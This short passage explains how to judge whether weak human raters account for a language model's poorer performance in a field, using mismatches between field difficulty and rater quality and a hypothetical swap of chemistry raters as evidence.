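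Indirect evidence of poor rating is weak when it comes only from fields that are hard for everyone. It can be fairly strong when it includes fields whose difficulty doesn't match the quality of their raters, such as one with plenty of training text but few competent raters, or one where models often fail but anyone can check the answer. Changing the raters would provide even better evidence. If a developer replaced its chemistry raters with better ones, and the next model improved in chemistry but not in physics, poor rating would be a good explanation for the earlier model's weaker chemistry, provided nothing else about the chemistry training had changed.
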